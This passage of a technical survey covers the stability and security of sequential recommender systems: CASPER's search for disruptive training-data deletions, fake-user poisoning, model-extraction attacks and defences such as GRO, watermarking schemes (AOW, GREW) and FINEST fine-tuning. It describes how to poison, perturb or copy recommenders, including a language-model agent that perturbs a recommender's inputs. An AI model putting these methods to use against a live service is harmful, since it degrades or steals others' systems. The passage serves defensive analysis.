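Suppose three customers of the outdoor shop, u1, u2 and u3, make five purchases in this order:

| Purchase | Customer and item | Links to | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | u1, tent | 3 (same customer), 4 (same item) | 4 |
| 2 | u2, stove | 3 (same item) | 2 |
| 3 | u1, stove | – | Not needed |
| 4 | u3, tent | 5 (same customer) | Not needed |
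| 5 | u3, lantern | – | Not needed |

Purchase 1 reaches purchases 3 and 4 directly and purchase 5 through purchase 4, so its count is 4, including itself. Purchase 2 reaches only purchase 3, so its count is 2. CASPER therefore chooses purchase 1. Counts for the other three are unnecessary because an interaction always has a lower count than any interaction that links to it.

An interaction with no incoming link must be the first for both its user and its item. The number of these starting points therefore can't exceed the number of users or the number of items, whichever is smaller, which helps keep the search fast. Oh and colleagues found that the running time grew roughly linearly with the number of interactions in the log, up to a million.

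The links make most sense for a model such as JODIE, which Kumar, Zhang and Leskovec (2019), in *Predicting Dynamic Embedding Trajectory in Temporal Interaction Networks*, introduced. JODIE keeps a changing vector for every user and every item. At each interaction, it computes the user's new vector as

u(t) = σ(W₁u(t⁻) + W₂i(t⁻) + W₃f + W₄Δ),

where u(t⁻) and i(t⁻) are the user's and item's vectors just before the interaction, f describes the interaction, Δ is the time since the user's previous one, and σ is a function that squeezes each entry into a fixed range. The W matrices are learned weights. A matching formula updates the item's vector from the user's. When u1 buys the tent, the tent's vector changes. When u3 buys the tent, that change passes into u3's vector, and from there into the lantern's. This is the same path that CASPER follows from purchase 1 to purchase 5.

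Most recommenders have no running item vectors like these, so in them u1's purchase can affect u3 only through the weights that all users share.

### Results on Foursquare

Oh and colleagues tested CASPER on JODIE, an LSTM, TiSASRec and LatentCross. TiSASRec is a self-attention model that also uses the time between interactions, and LatentCross is a recurrent model that uses context such as time differences.

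They also adapted two existing methods for comparison. TracIn uses gradients saved during training to estimate which interaction reduced the model's error most. RevAdv, the poisoning method described earlier, designs a fake user, and the adapted version then deletes the first interaction of the most similar real user.

The table shows rank-biased overlap (RBO) after one deletion, where 1 means that the lists didn't change:

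| Deleted interaction | LSTM | TiSASRec | JODIE | LatentCross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any, at random | 0.780 | 0.912 | 0.832 | 0.934 |
| A random user's first | 0.788 | 0.878 | 0.821 | 0.856 |
| A random user's last | 0.776 | 0.852 | 0.842 | 0.961 |
| TracIn's choice | 0.773 | 0.855 | 0.871 | 0.963 |
| RevAdv's choice | 0.779 | 0.891 | 0.719 | 0.740 |
| CASPER's choice | 0.771 | 0.845 | 0.790 | 0.666 |

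CASPER's deletion disturbed LatentCross's recommendation lists far more than a random deletion did. Of the four models, LatentCross was the most stable under random deletion but the least stable under CASPER's, so an operator who tested only random deletions would have picked the most vulnerable model.

For the LSTM, CASPER's deletion scored only 0.009 below a random one, and it hardly mattered which interaction was missing. For JODIE, RevAdv found a more disruptive deletion than CASPER did. A CASPER score therefore shows that a change at least this disruptive exists, but a worse one may also exist.

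Replacing the item in an interaction can change recommendations more than deleting the interaction. When Oh and colleagues replaced the item in CASPER's chosen interaction with the least popular item in the catalogue, RBO fell to 0.519 for LatentCross and 0.523 for JODIE, compared with 0.949 and 0.941 for a random replacement. They suggest that an unpopular item changes the user's vector and the model's weights the most. For the LSTM, a popular item had a slightly larger effect than the least popular one.

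These results are averages over three repetitions. CASPER always chooses the same interaction from a given log, so repeating the test with new seeds measures the effect of deleting that one interaction and doesn't test how well the method chooses in general. Deleting the oldest interaction in the log would be a useful extra control, because it has no incoming links and, in a dense log, probably reaches almost everything that CASPER's choice does.

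Oh, Ustun and colleagues (2024), in *FINEST*, a method for making recommenders more stable, tested CASPER again with 0.1% of the training interactions deleted, or about 170 on Foursquare. The table gives RBO followed by the Jaccard similarity of the top ten, for models without the new method:

| Dataset and model | Random deletions | CASPER deletions |
|---|---|---|
| Foursquare, LSTM | 0.710 / 0.168 | 0.646 / 0.114 |
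| Foursquare, TiSASRec | 0.768 / 0.273 | 0.779 / 0.284 |
| Foursquare, BERT4Rec | 0.795 / 0.354 | 0.796 / 0.357 |
| LastFM, LSTM | 0.769 / 0.269 | 0.700 / 0.172 |
| LastFM, TiSASRec | 0.753 / 0.275 | 0.694 / 0.200 |
| LastFM, BERT4Rec | 0.754 / 0.316 | 0.754 / 0.316 |

CASPER did no better than chance against BERT4Rec on either dataset, or against TiSASRec on Foursquare. If it finds no harmful set of deletions for one of these models, that isn't evidence that none exists.

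The new scores also help determine how much weight the published RBO gives to the top of the list. With CASPER's deletions, the LSTM on Foursquare had a Jaccard similarity of 0.114, so its old and new lists shared about two of their top ten items. If p were 0.9, the RBO of such lists could be at most about 0.66. To reach that limit, both lists would need the same two items in the first two places, and each list's remaining eight items would have to appear directly below the top ten of the other list. The published RBO of 0.646 is implausibly close to this limit.

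The published RBO therefore probably gives the lower ranks much more weight than the formula does. This would also explain why Oh and colleagues put the score for two random rankings at about 0.5. If so, replacing one item reshuffled LatentCross's ranking of the catalogue almost completely.

### Why early changes can spread further

Oh and colleagues designed CASPER after testing how the timing of a change affects LatentCross. They changed one interaction at a time, ten times for each kind of change, and measured the average RBO:

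| Interaction changed | Deletion | Replacement | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random user's first | 0.856 | 0.842 | 0.740 |
| Any, at random | 0.934 | 0.949 | 0.935 |
| A random user's last | 0.961 | 0.985 | 0.964 |

Early changes disturbed the recommendation lists most in all three cases. Oh and colleagues attribute this to the order of training. Some recommenders process the log in time-ordered batches, so a change in an early batch alters the model's weights at the start of every later batch.

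t-Batch, Kumar and colleagues' method for training JODIE, illustrates such an order. It lets each user and item appear at most once per batch and keeps each one's interactions in time order. The five purchases in the shop would form three batches, with purchases 1 and 2 in the first, 3 and 4 in the second, and 5 in the third. Every link in CASPER's graph leads from one batch to a later one.

If a program shuffles the interactions instead, it may process purchase 5 before purchase 1. The model's weights then no longer change in the order that the links suggest, and CASPER's count becomes less reliable. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that CASPER may make a worse choice for models trained without time-ordered batches.

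Batch order may not be the whole explanation, because training passes through the data many times. Oh and colleagues allowed up to 50 passes, so a change in the last batch of the first pass could still affect up to 49 more.

The model's input may matter more than the order of the batches. The average Foursquare user had about 82 training interactions. In a model that reads the whole history, deleting the first interaction changes the input for about 80 later predictions, while deleting the last removes only one training example. This difference would exist even with shuffled batches. An auditor can tell the two explanations apart by running the same early and late deletions once with ordered batches and once with shuffled ones.

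The advantage of early changes was much weaker in the other models. For the LSTM, deleting a user's first, last or a random interaction gave almost the same score. For TiSASRec, deleting the last interaction changed the lists more than deleting the first. Both models use only the latest 50 interactions, so the first interaction of a user with a long history may not have been in the input. CASPER also leaves these older interactions out of its graph, which shortens the chains it can find.

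### Users with poor recommendations see less stable lists

An average RBO can hide large differences between users. Oh and colleagues ranked users by how accurate their recommendations were, measured by mean reciprocal rank, and compared the top fifth, the bottom fifth and everyone in between. With LatentCross on Foursquare, the bottom fifth had the least stable top-ten lists under every method of choosing the change. CASPER's deletions produced the same pattern on LastFM.

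In 2024, Oh and colleagues again found a difference in stability between the high-accuracy and low-accuracy groups, with a relative difference of 143% for BERT4Rec on LastFM.

One likely reason is that the model has little basis for choosing between items for these users. A small change in the weights won't swap the head torch, scored at 1.40, with the next item at 0.90, but it can reorder all ten items scored between 0.70 and 0.72. *Assumption-free stability for ranking problems* (2025) provides some indirect support. In its film rankings, short top-k lists were more stable than long ones because there was less ambiguity among the first few films.

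Repeat behaviour could also contribute. People who visit the same café every morning are easy to predict, and any retrained model will probably recommend that café again. An auditor can check this by comparing users with similar shares of repeat visits.

The users with the least useful recommendations also have the least consistent ones, so an operator should report stability for each accuracy group. Grouping users by the original model's accuracy and keeping those groups fixed prevents the change from moving users between groups. The results don't show that the changes made poor recommendations worse, because a new list may be no less accurate than the old one.

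*A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* (2024) measures how far one user's actions can change another user's recommendations. Averaged over many pairs of users, a recurrent recommender was more stable than matrix factorisation. The framework also shows why stability alone is a poor goal, since a recommender that always gives a user the same item is perfectly stable.

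### Removing part of everyone's history

Betello and colleagues tested a much larger change by removing between one and ten training interactions from the beginning, middle or end of every user's history. Interactions removed from the beginning represent what a user did on other services before signing up, those from the middle represent activity during a break, and those from the end represent activity after the user left.

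The two cases below are for ten removed interactions and show the change in NDCG@20 and the Finite RBO (FRBO) of the top 20:

| Part removed | SASRec on MovieLens-1M: NDCG change / FRBO | GRU4Rec on Foursquare New York: NDCG change / FRBO |
|---|---|---|
| Beginning | −0.07% / 0.399 | −0.94% / 0.105 |
| Middle | −0.73% / 0.385 | −0.44% / 0.110 |
| End | −56.0% / 0.080 | −7.39% / 0.089 |

Removing the latest interactions reduced accuracy by far the most. The test item is the last in each user's history, so the latest training interactions are the ones most like it. Without them, the model has to learn about current behaviour from older data.

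Removing the beginning from MovieLens-1M barely affected accuracy, but it changed the recommendation lists more than changing only the seed did. With only the seed changed, SASRec had an FRBO of 0.549. On the New York data, removing the beginning or middle gave about the same scores as changing the seed, so those scores are no evidence that the missing data mattered.

Betello and colleagues suggest that Foursquare was less affected because its users have longer histories and its catalogue is larger. Ten interactions are about 10% of the median history in MovieLens-1M and 6% in Foursquare's New York data. The two columns also compare different models, so they can't show how much of the difference comes from the data.

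Oh and colleagues found early changes more disruptive, which seems to conflict with these findings, but the two groups measured different effects. Oh and colleagues changed one interaction and measured how much the recommendation lists changed, while accuracy hardly moved. Betello and colleagues removed up to 60,400 interactions from MovieLens-1M, about 6% of the data, and mainly measured how much accuracy the model lost.

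The choice of measure is only part of the explanation, since removing the latest interactions also produced the lowest FRBO in both cases. The size of the change matters too. Removing one early interaction slightly alters training but leaves intact what the model learns about users, whereas removing everyone's latest ten takes away information that the rest of the log can't replace.

An operator may need both tests. Deleting a single early interaction shows how sensitive the recommendation lists are to a small correction, while removing every user's recent interactions shows what would happen if a logging fault lost the last week of data.

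How quickly a model adapts to new behaviour could affect both results. *Measuring the stability and plasticity of recommender systems* (Lavoura, Jungnickel and Vinagre, 2025) proposes measuring how well a recommender retains old patterns after retraining and how quickly it learns new ones. Preliminary results for three types of algorithm on the GoodReads book dataset suggest a possible trade-off between the two. Stability here means remembering past behaviour, so a model could score well on it and still have a low RLS.

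### What an outsider could change

CASPER needs the training log and the maximum history length the model accepts, but not the model's weights or architecture. An attacker who can only send histories and read the returned lists has neither the log nor a way to edit it. A surrogate doesn't supply the log, because it imitates the victim's lists and not the real sequence of customer interactions. *Spattack* (2025) similarly objects to poisoning research that assumes access to the complete interaction history, because real data is often spread out or private.

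According to *Diversity-aware Dual-promotion Poisoning Attack on Sequential Recommendation*, visitors to a service can commonly see part of other users' interaction records. An attacker could use public reviews to count some of CASPER's links, but missing interactions would break many of the chains. The attacker also couldn't delete another customer's review or insert a purchase dated three years ago.

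An outsider can normally only add new interactions. For LatentCross, inserting one late in a user's history left an RBO of 0.964, compared with 0.740 for an early insertion, so the changes an outsider can make were also the mildest. In CASPER's graph, a new purchase at the end of the log reaches only itself. For TiSASRec, however, replacing a user's last item disturbed the lists more than replacing the first, with scores of 0.855 and 0.889 respectively.

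More fake data might have a larger effect. In *The Role of Fake Users in Sequential Recommender Systems*, Betello (2024) added fake users to the training data, equal in number to between 1% and 20% of the real users. At 20%, this added 1,208 users and about 199,000 interactions to MovieLens-1M. The fake users chose random items, popular items, unpopular items or, in the film data, items from one genre. Creating these users doesn't require real users' individual histories, although choosing items by popularity requires item statistics.

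Accuracy for real users changed little. For SASRec in New York, NDCG even rose slightly when the fake users chose unpopular places. Betello reports that the recommendation lists changed far more, with about half the items unchanged on MovieLens and almost none on Foursquare.

Much of that change may come from retraining. On MovieLens-1M, Jaccard similarity with fake users was about 0.35. In earlier experiments by Betello and colleagues, changing only the seed gave 0.347 for GRU4Rec but 0.569 for SASRec. For SASRec on the Tokyo data, similarity was close to 0 with fake users and 0.267 with a new seed, which is stronger evidence that the fake users had an effect. But the studies prepared the data differently, and Betello and colleagues didn't report a seed-only comparison for the new experiments.

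Adding fake users also did little to steer the recommendations, so disturbing many lists is much easier than controlling what appears on them. On MovieLens-100K, popular films made up 5.73% of the recommended items before the change, 5.68% after adding users who chose popular films, and 5.45% after adding users who chose unpopular ones.

Early interactions can disappear even without an attacker. *ERASE* (2026), a benchmark for removing data from trained recommenders, gives the example of a user with an addiction who wants past interactions with alcohol deleted. Operators also remove activity by spammers. These deletions follow a pattern, so random deletions may not represent them well.

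*ERASE* also criticises earlier benchmarks for removing up to 5% of the data at once, because operators who retrain weekly or monthly mostly need to remove small batches between retrainings. A stability audit could therefore delete small groups of related interactions, including old ones, and compare the effect with that of changing the interaction CASPER selects.

### Attacks meant to lower accuracy

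Other untargeted attacks are designed to make recommendations worse, not merely different. They usually require more fake data or more access than changing a single interaction does.

*Multi-agent Attacks for Black-box Social Recommendations* (2023) studies attacks on recommenders that use friendships as well as interactions. The attacker can't see the model or anyone's interactions, but can see who is connected to whom, as on the question-and-answer sites Quora and Zhihu. The attack adds fake users, with item histories and social links chosen to increase the recommender's error. Operators of such services should therefore test their recommenders against false connections as well as false purchases.

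Several attacks target federated recommenders, which train partly on users' devices and collect the resulting model updates on a server. An attacker who controls some devices can send harmful updates directly. *Untargeted Attack against Federated Recommendation Systems via Poisonous Item Embeddings* (2022) describes ClusterAttack, which pulls item vectors into a few tight groups. If the head torch, water filter and rucksack ended up with nearly the same vector, their scores for the camper would all be about 1.24 instead of 1.40, 1.22 and 1.10, and tiny differences would decide their order.

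*FedAttack* (2022) argues that adding noise or reversing labels may have very little effect on a federated recommender. It adds that each user's data usually involves few items, so a device updates only a few item vectors. It proposes a more carefully designed attack that uses a small share of malicious devices. *UA-FedRec* (2022) argues that general untargeted attacks on federated learning usually need an impractically large share of malicious devices. Neither threat applies directly to a shop that trains on its own servers, because outsiders can't submit model updates.

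Changes to a user's input can lower accuracy without any retraining. *RaSeRec* (2024) added random items equal to 10%, 20% or 30% of each test history's length, and accuracy fell significantly. Retrieving similar patterns from other histories reduced the damage but didn't remove it. Changing a single training interaction had almost no effect on accuracy in Oh and colleagues' tests, but several wrong items in a user's input history can worsen that user's recommendations.

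Recommenders built on language models have the same weakness. *CheatAgent* (2025) uses a language-model agent to make small changes to the input of a recommender whose internals it can't see. *Retrieval-Augmented Purifier for Robust LLM-Empowered Recommendation* (2025) writes the attacker's problem as

δ = argmax D(R(x̂), y), with |δ| < Δ,

where δ is the set of inserted items, x̂ the altered input, R the recommender's output, y the correct answer and D the difference between them. The limit Δ keeps the change small.

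The formula compares the output with the correct answer rather than with the recommendations before the attack, so it measures lost accuracy. The accompanying definition of vulnerability, however, refers to recommendations that vary significantly.

Recent tests of random training errors also focus on accuracy. *Pathwise Alignment for Collaborative Filtering* (2026) randomly removed some training interactions or replaced their items, without retuning the models. Its model was the most accurate throughout on Food, where users have about six interactions each. On a denser MovieLens dataset, with about 150 interactions per user, it lost the lead at most levels of replacement. The most accurate model under errors can therefore change with the dataset and the amount of noise. These results don't show how many customers received different lists.

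## Making a recommender harder to copy

Someone who wants to copy a recommender can use every list it returns as training data, so the simplest protection is to return fewer items.

### Shorter lists

Zhao and colleagues copied a NARM recommender for the Beauty dataset using returned lists of different lengths, from 10 items to 200. As the lists grew, the surrogate's recommendations improved and agreed more closely with the victim's. A list of 10 gives the attacker only nine comparisons between neighbouring items, instead of the 99 in a list of 100, and fewer items to choose from when extending a history autoregressively.

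If a shop displays only ten items but its interface returns 100, the interface can return just those ten without customers losing anything. A shop that lets people scroll further would have to limit how far they can scroll.

The test covered one model and one dataset, and it didn't include an attacker who sends more queries to make up for shorter lists. An auditor who has saved the answers to random histories can estimate the effect of shorter lists without new queries, by cutting the saved lists to ten items and training another surrogate on them. Autoregressive histories need new queries, because the attacker chose many of their items from list positions that the cut removes.

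### Random items in every list

Zhao and colleagues also tried replacing a tenth of each list with random items from the catalogue. These are the results for NARM on Beauty, before and after the change:

| Histories sent | Agreement@10 | Surrogate's Recall@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.626 / 0.356 | 0.470 / 0.365 |
| Autoregressive | 0.321 / 0.323 | 0.364 / 0.360 |
| LLM4MEA | 0.639 / 0.448 | 0.467 / 0.397 |

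The change weakened the strongest attack by 30%, but LLM4MEA still copied the protected recommender better than the autoregressive method copied the unprotected one.

The autoregressive attack may have escaped harm because the random items gave it the catalogue coverage it lacked. About 25,000 of its 250,000 picks would now be random products, enough to reach over a third of the Beauty catalogue. This could offset the damage from the false items in the lists.

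The paper doesn't state whether agreement compares the surrogate with the victim's original lists or the altered ones. Altered lists would lower every score by about a tenth, because no surrogate can predict a random item. With an equally good surrogate, the autoregressive score would then have dropped to about 0.29, but it stayed at 0.32, which suggests the comparison used the original lists. Either way, a tenth is too little to explain the other two drops.

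Zhao and colleagues call the effect on recommendations slight but give no figure. If the replacements fall evenly over the list, a customer who sees ten items gets one random product on average, and a tenth of the correct recommendations disappear. *Inferring Sensitive Attributes from Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (2026) proposes a milder version for a different purpose, to stop people from deducing a user's private characteristics from the recommendations. It keeps the first few items and puts the random ones at the end. But a shop willing to put random items at the end of its lists could show shorter lists instead.

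The test did not include an attacker who knows about the replacements. If the recommender draws new random items for every call, two answers to the same history will differ mainly in those items, which reveals them to the attacker. The operator can prevent this by always making the same replacements for the same history, but that version needs to be tested separately.

### Training the victim to mislead a copy

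Gradient-based Ranking Optimization (GRO), the method in *Defense Against Model Extraction Attacks on Recommender Systems*, changes the victim's training instead of altering its finished lists. The aim is to minimise

L_victim − L_surrogate,

where L_victim is the victim's ordinary training error and L_surrogate is the error that remains after a surrogate has learned to imitate the victim as well as it can. The operator can't see the attacker's surrogate, so GRO trains a stand-in called the student. The student has the victim's architecture and learns from its lists through the margin comparisons described earlier.

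To mislead the student, GRO must find which changes to a list would increase the student's error. A list has no gradient, since an item is either in a given place or not. GRO therefore writes the list as a table of zeros and ones, called a swap matrix, with a row for each place and a column for each item in the catalogue. Multiplying this matrix by the student's scores puts those scores in the victim's order for the margin comparisons. Each entry in the matrix has a gradient, which estimates how the student's error would change if that item moved into that place.

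Take the earlier example, in which the victim lists stove, lantern, boots and the student scores them 2.0, 2.4 and 1.0. The other items are a map (1.2), socks (0.8) and a paperback (0.3). By the chain rule, the gradient for an item in a given place is the item's score multiplied by the effect of that place's score on the error. The largest gradient in a row therefore belongs to either the student's highest-scoring item or its lowest:

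| Place | Listed item | Effect of a higher score on the student's error | Item with the largest gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stove | Reduces it | Paperback |
| 2 | Lantern | Increases it | Lantern |
| 3 | Boots | Reduces it | Paperback |

The paperback can't hold two places, and a list that starts with it would be of little use to a camper. GRO therefore only pushes the victim towards this result, by adding a swap loss to its training:

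L_swap = (1/k) · Σ max(0, v(aᵢ) − v(bᵢ) + m),

where v is the victim's own score, aᵢ the item it listed in place i, bᵢ the item with the largest gradient there, and m a margin. If the victim scores the stove 3.0, the lantern 2.5, the boots 2.0 and the paperback 0.5, and m is 0, the swap loss is (2.5 + 0 + 1.5)/3, or 1.33. Training can reduce it by raising the paperback's score or lowering those of the stove and boots. The ordinary training loss resists this, and a weight λ on the swap loss sets the balance. Once training ends, the operator discards the student and deploys the victim.

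First place is especially exposed. No item ranks above it, so a higher score there can never increase the student's error. Whenever that place has a gradient at all, it points to the student's lowest-scoring item. This fits the accuracy figures that the group behind GRO published later, when Zhang, Long and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Recommender Systems*, compared it with a method of their own. The cells give the recall of a BERT4Rec victim without and with GRO, measured over the whole catalogue:

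| Dataset | Recall@1 | Recall@10 |
|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M | 3.65% / 2.58% | 20.16% / 18.08% |
| MovieLens-20M | 2.80% / 2.26% | 14.96% / 13.95% |
| Steam | 12.13% / 11.99% | 19.93% / 19.87% |
| Beauty | 0.42% / 0.45% | 2.96% / 2.85% |

On MovieLens-1M, the victim model ranked the correct item first 29% less often and in the top ten 10% less often. On Steam it lost almost no accuracy, but the best λ was only 0.001, compared with 0.1 for MovieLens-1M and 1.0 for MovieLens-20M. The GRO experiments showed no clear rule for choosing λ, so an operator would have to try several values and attack its own model each time.

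The main test of protection used Yue and colleagues' attack, with 3,000 autoregressive histories and lists of 100 items, to compare GRO with simply shuffling or reversing each list. On both MovieLens datasets, GRO preserved more of the victim's accuracy than either alternative and left the attacker with the least accurate surrogate. On Steam, GRO reduced the victim's accuracy slightly more than the alternatives did, but it was the only one that protected the victim, since surrogates trained on shuffled or reversed lists recommended about as well as the victim, or better. GRO also worked when the surrogate was NARM instead of BERT4Rec. In a further test on MovieLens-1M, reversing the lists protected the victim about as well as GRO when the attacker had 1,000 histories, but failed with 5,000.

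These tests didn't measure agreement between the surrogate's lists and the target's. A surrogate that reproduced GRO's distorted lists would also recommend badly, but it could still be useful for designing attacks.

The student also closely resembles the attacker in the test, because both use the same margin comparisons. The 2026 attack by Zhang and colleagues adds a second training target, which gives each place on the list a value 3% lower than the place above it. GRO's tests didn't cover that attack, or one that uses random histories or a language model as the shopper. GRO also learns its distortions on real customers' histories, so it may protect less well against queries with histories that no customer would produce, while real customers still get the full distortion in their recommendations.

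### Limiting and inspecting queries

A query limit well above normal use doesn't affect ordinary customers, but a single synthetic history looks like normal use. A MovieLens-1M user has about 165 ratings on average, and one synthetic history takes 199 calls. The attack is conspicuous only in total, since its 995,000 calls nearly equal the million ratings in the dataset. On Steam, its 245,000 calls are only 6% of the recorded interactions. That volume would be harder to notice on a busy service with far more page views than reviews.

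A query limit has to apply to everything one source sends, so it works only to the extent that the operator can tell which requests belong together. The published evidence comes from offline experiments that give attackers smaller query budgets, and Wang and colleagues designed Sim4Rec for small budgets. None of the extraction studies discussed here tests a limit on a working service, where the operator could also measure how many honest customers it blocks.

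An operator could look for unnatural histories instead of counting queries. Yue and colleagues expect this to be difficult because their generated histories resemble normal behaviour. *Defense Against Model Extraction Attacks on Recommender Systems* adds that real customers behave irregularly, that abnormal sequences have no clear definition, and that attackers can change their query patterns. These are arguments rather than test results. Zhang and colleagues' 2026 study examines how well the altered histories used for profile pollution evade detection, but not the queries used for copying.

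Published figures suggest a simple test that might catch the basic attacks. Real customers often depart from the victim's lists, unlike autoregressive histories. The table gives the share of next items that appear in the victim's top 100:

| Dataset | Random histories | Real customers | Autoregressive histories |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M | 2.9% | 60.6% | 100% |
| Steam | 0.8% | 43.7% | 100% |
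| Beauty | 0.2% | 11.7% | 100% |

The figures for real customers are the Recall@100 of the unprotected BERT4Rec models in *Watermarking Recommender Systems*. The other figures are inferred from how the histories are made. Random histories follow the recommender's lists less often than real customers' histories do, and autoregressive histories follow them more often.

The gap would be smaller on a live service, because people click on what the recommender shows them. A customer who browses only through recommendations would look much like the autoregressive attacker, so the operator should set the threshold using its own click records. Even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would wrongly flag about 40 of the 40,226 customers in the Beauty dataset. The test would also miss an attacker who sends real histories from a leaked log.

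### Proving ownership afterwards

A watermark is a hidden pattern that an owner builds into a model to recognise copies later. It doesn't prevent copying, and the owner can check only models it can query. These may include a rival shop's recommender, but not a surrogate that an attacker keeps private to design attacks.

*Watermarking Recommender Systems* introduces autoregressive out-of-distribution watermarking (AOW), which teaches the model a sequence of items that no customer would choose. The owner starts with one item, uses an ordinary version of the model to rank the catalogue, and picks the next item from the bottom 100, repeating this until the sequence has, say, five items. The owner then adds copies of the sequence to the training data, one for every ten real users. To test a suspect model, the owner submits the first item, then the first two, and so on, checking each time whether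 the model predicts the next item.

A five-item watermark reduced the BERT4Rec victim's Recall@10 from 20.16% to 19.69% on MovieLens-1M, and by less than 0.1 percentage points on Steam and Beauty. Zhang and colleagues then copied the watermarked models with Yue and colleagues' attack, using 3,000 histories. On three of the four datasets, every predicted item was still in the surrogate's top ten, and on Beauty about three-quarters were. An unrelated MovieLens-1M model that ranked items at random would have about a 1 in 14 billion chance of placing all four predicted items in its top ten.

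Longer watermarks would be stronger evidence of copying, but they survive it less well. With a 20-item watermark, the share in the top ten fell to 11% on MovieLens-1M and zero on Beauty. Zhang and colleagues found that further training the marked MovieLens-20M model on generated histories, equal to 20% of the original number, largely removed the watermark but also made the model much less accurate.

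*Green-Red Watermarking for Recommender Systems* proposes GREW, a watermark that doesn't use fake sequences. A secret key and the customer's history divide the catalogue into green and red items, with similar items usually getting the same colour. The model adds a small bonus to the scores of green items that are already near the top. The bonus is smaller when the model is confident in its ranking. Suppose that for the camper the rucksack is green and the water filter is red. A bonus of 0.15 would lift the rucksack from 1.10 to 1.25, past the water filter's 1.22. One such swap isn't enough to identify a marked model, but overall it recommends more green items than an unmarked model would.

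GREW reduced accuracy only slightly in most tests. The largest loss was for NARM on MovieLens-1M, where Recall@10 fell from 27.56% to 26.29%, compared with 23.15% under AOW. GREW also made copying somewhat harder. Agreement@10 fell from 0.498 to 0.419 for BERT4Rec and from 0.424 to 0.326 for SASRec, although agreement on the top item rose slightly for SASRec. The attack was again Yue and colleagues' 2021 method.

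The GREW paper reports that GREW's watermark survives copying with 96% to 100% confidence, while AOW's mostly drops to zero. These numbers measure different things, because GREW's are one minus a p-value, while several of AOW's match the published share of watermark items that the surrogate ranked first. When an item counts if it ranks anywhere in the top five, AOW's five-item watermark on MovieLens-1M also scores 100% in the GREW paper. GREW's 96% corresponds to a p-value of 0.04, far weaker than the paper's own standard of 0.00001.

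GREW's ownership test has a more serious problem. It calculates

Z = (p − γ) / √(γ(1 − γ)/N),

where p is the share of green items among N recommendations and γ is the share expected from an unmarked model. A Z above 4 counts as proof of ownership. The formula treats every recommendation as an independent draw, but similar items tend to share a colour and also tend to appear on the same lists. Unmarked models can therefore stray much further from γ than the formula allows.

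In the published data, with γ at 33%, an unmarked SASRec model recommended 33.9% green items over 120,800 places. That gives a Z of 6.9, or 4.4 if 33% is a rounded third, so the test would wrongly identify the model as a copy. The surrogates copied from marked models scored only 5.1 and 6.5. An owner could get a fairer test from the same lists by repeating the calculation with a thousand random keys and claiming ownership only if the real key scores well above them.

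*Data Watermarking for Sequential Recommender Systems* (2024) marks the interaction data instead of the model, so that the data's owner can show that someone trained on the dataset or on a particular user's records. This could help if an interaction log leaks. The method isn't designed to identify a surrogate trained only on a victim model's outputs for invented histories, because the attacker never had the marked records.

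## Making recommendations stable under changed data

An operator can't keep interaction data from changing, but it can train a recommender so that small changes affect its recommendation lists less. FINEST (Oh et al., 2024) fine-tunes a trained sequential recommender to reproduce its original lists while parts of the data change.

### How FINEST works

The method has five steps, and the last four repeat 50 times:

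1. Run the trained model on every training example and save its ranked lists as reference lists.
2. Pick 1% of the training interactions at random. For each one, delete it, replace its item or insert a new interaction just before it, with equal probability. The new item is always the least popular in the catalogue, because earlier tests found that this usually disturbed lists the most.
3. Calculate the ordinary next-item error on the changed data.
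4. For the examples that step 2 left alone, calculate a penalty for departing from the reference lists.
5. Add the two together and update the model's weights.

Each round makes new changes, so the model can't adapt to one particular set of them.

Let s₁, s₂ and so on be the model's current scores for the items in the order of the reference list. To preserve the top K, the penalty is

Σ max(0, sₖ₊₁ − sₖ + λ₁) + Σ max(0, sₖ₊ₖ′ − sₖ + λ₂), with K′ = K in the second index,

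where the first sum covers the K − 1 neighbouring pairs in the top K, and the second compares each of the top K items with the one K places below it. The total loss is the next-item error plus λ times the penalty. Oh and colleagues used the top 200 items of each reference list, so K was 100, with both margins at 0.1 and λ at 1.

FINEST's loss is nearly the same as the one Yue and colleagues used to train a surrogate, except that the model now copies itself. Their loss compares listed items with random ones, while FINEST compares them with the items just below the top K, which are the most likely to displace a listed item.

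Suppose K is 2 and the camper's reference list starts with head torch, water filter, rucksack, map. After a round of changes, the model scores them 1.30, 1.35, 1.28 and 0.70:

| Comparison | Required lead | Actual lead | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head torch over water filter | 0.1 | −0.05 | 0.15 |
| Head torch over rucksack | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Water filter over map | 0.1 | 0.65 | 0 |

The total is 0.23, and training reduces it mainly by raising the head torch's score.

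### Results and ablations

The tests used 1.29 million LastFM music plays, 192,602 Foursquare check-ins and 134,489 Reddit posts. Oh and colleagues deleted 0.1% of the training interactions, either at random or with CASPER, their method for finding disruptive changes. The table gives RLS, measured as the Jaccard similarity of the top ten, without and with FINEST:

| Dataset and model | Random deletions | CASPER deletions |
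|---|---|---|
| LastFM, TiSASRec | 0.275 / 0.659 | 0.200 / 0.519 |
| LastFM, BERT4Rec | 0.316 / 0.482 | 0.316 / 0.476 |
| LastFM, LSTM | 0.269 / 0.590 | 0.172 / 0.335 |
| Foursquare, TiSASRec | 0.273 / 0.651 | 0.284 / 0.650 |
| Foursquare, BERT4Rec | 0.354 / 0.508 | 0.357 / 0.506 |
| Foursquare, LSTM | 0.168 / 0.412 | 0.114 / 0.217 |

The average rises from 0.26 to 0.50. In a list of ten, the number of unchanged items increases from roughly three or four to between five and seven. The LSTM on Foursquare still replaced most of its top ten after CASPER's deletions.

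Accuracy improved slightly on LastFM, where Recall@10 rose from 0.277 to 0.299 for TiSASRec, from 0.318 to 0.343 for BERT4Rec and from 0.235 to 0.252 for the LSTM. Oh and colleagues attribute this to the changed training examples, which add variety and may remove some noise.

They also removed parts of the method in turn, using BERT4Rec on LastFM with CASPER deletions:

| Version | Jaccard | Mean reciprocal rank | Recall@10 |
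|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.316 | 0.158 | 0.318 |
| No simulated changes | 0.435 | 0.163 | 0.332 |
| No penalty | 0.366 | 0.167 | 0.337 |
| Penalty without the order part | 0.466 | 0.166 | 0.338 |
| Penalty without the lower-ranked competitors | 0.425 | 0.171 | 0.351 |
| Full method | 0.476 | 0.168 | 0.343 |

Removing the simulated changes leaves three-quarters of the gain in similarity, and removing the order part leaves 94%. Most of the improvement in mean reciprocal rank comes from further training without the penalty rather than from copying the old lists, and the most accurate version was not the most stable.

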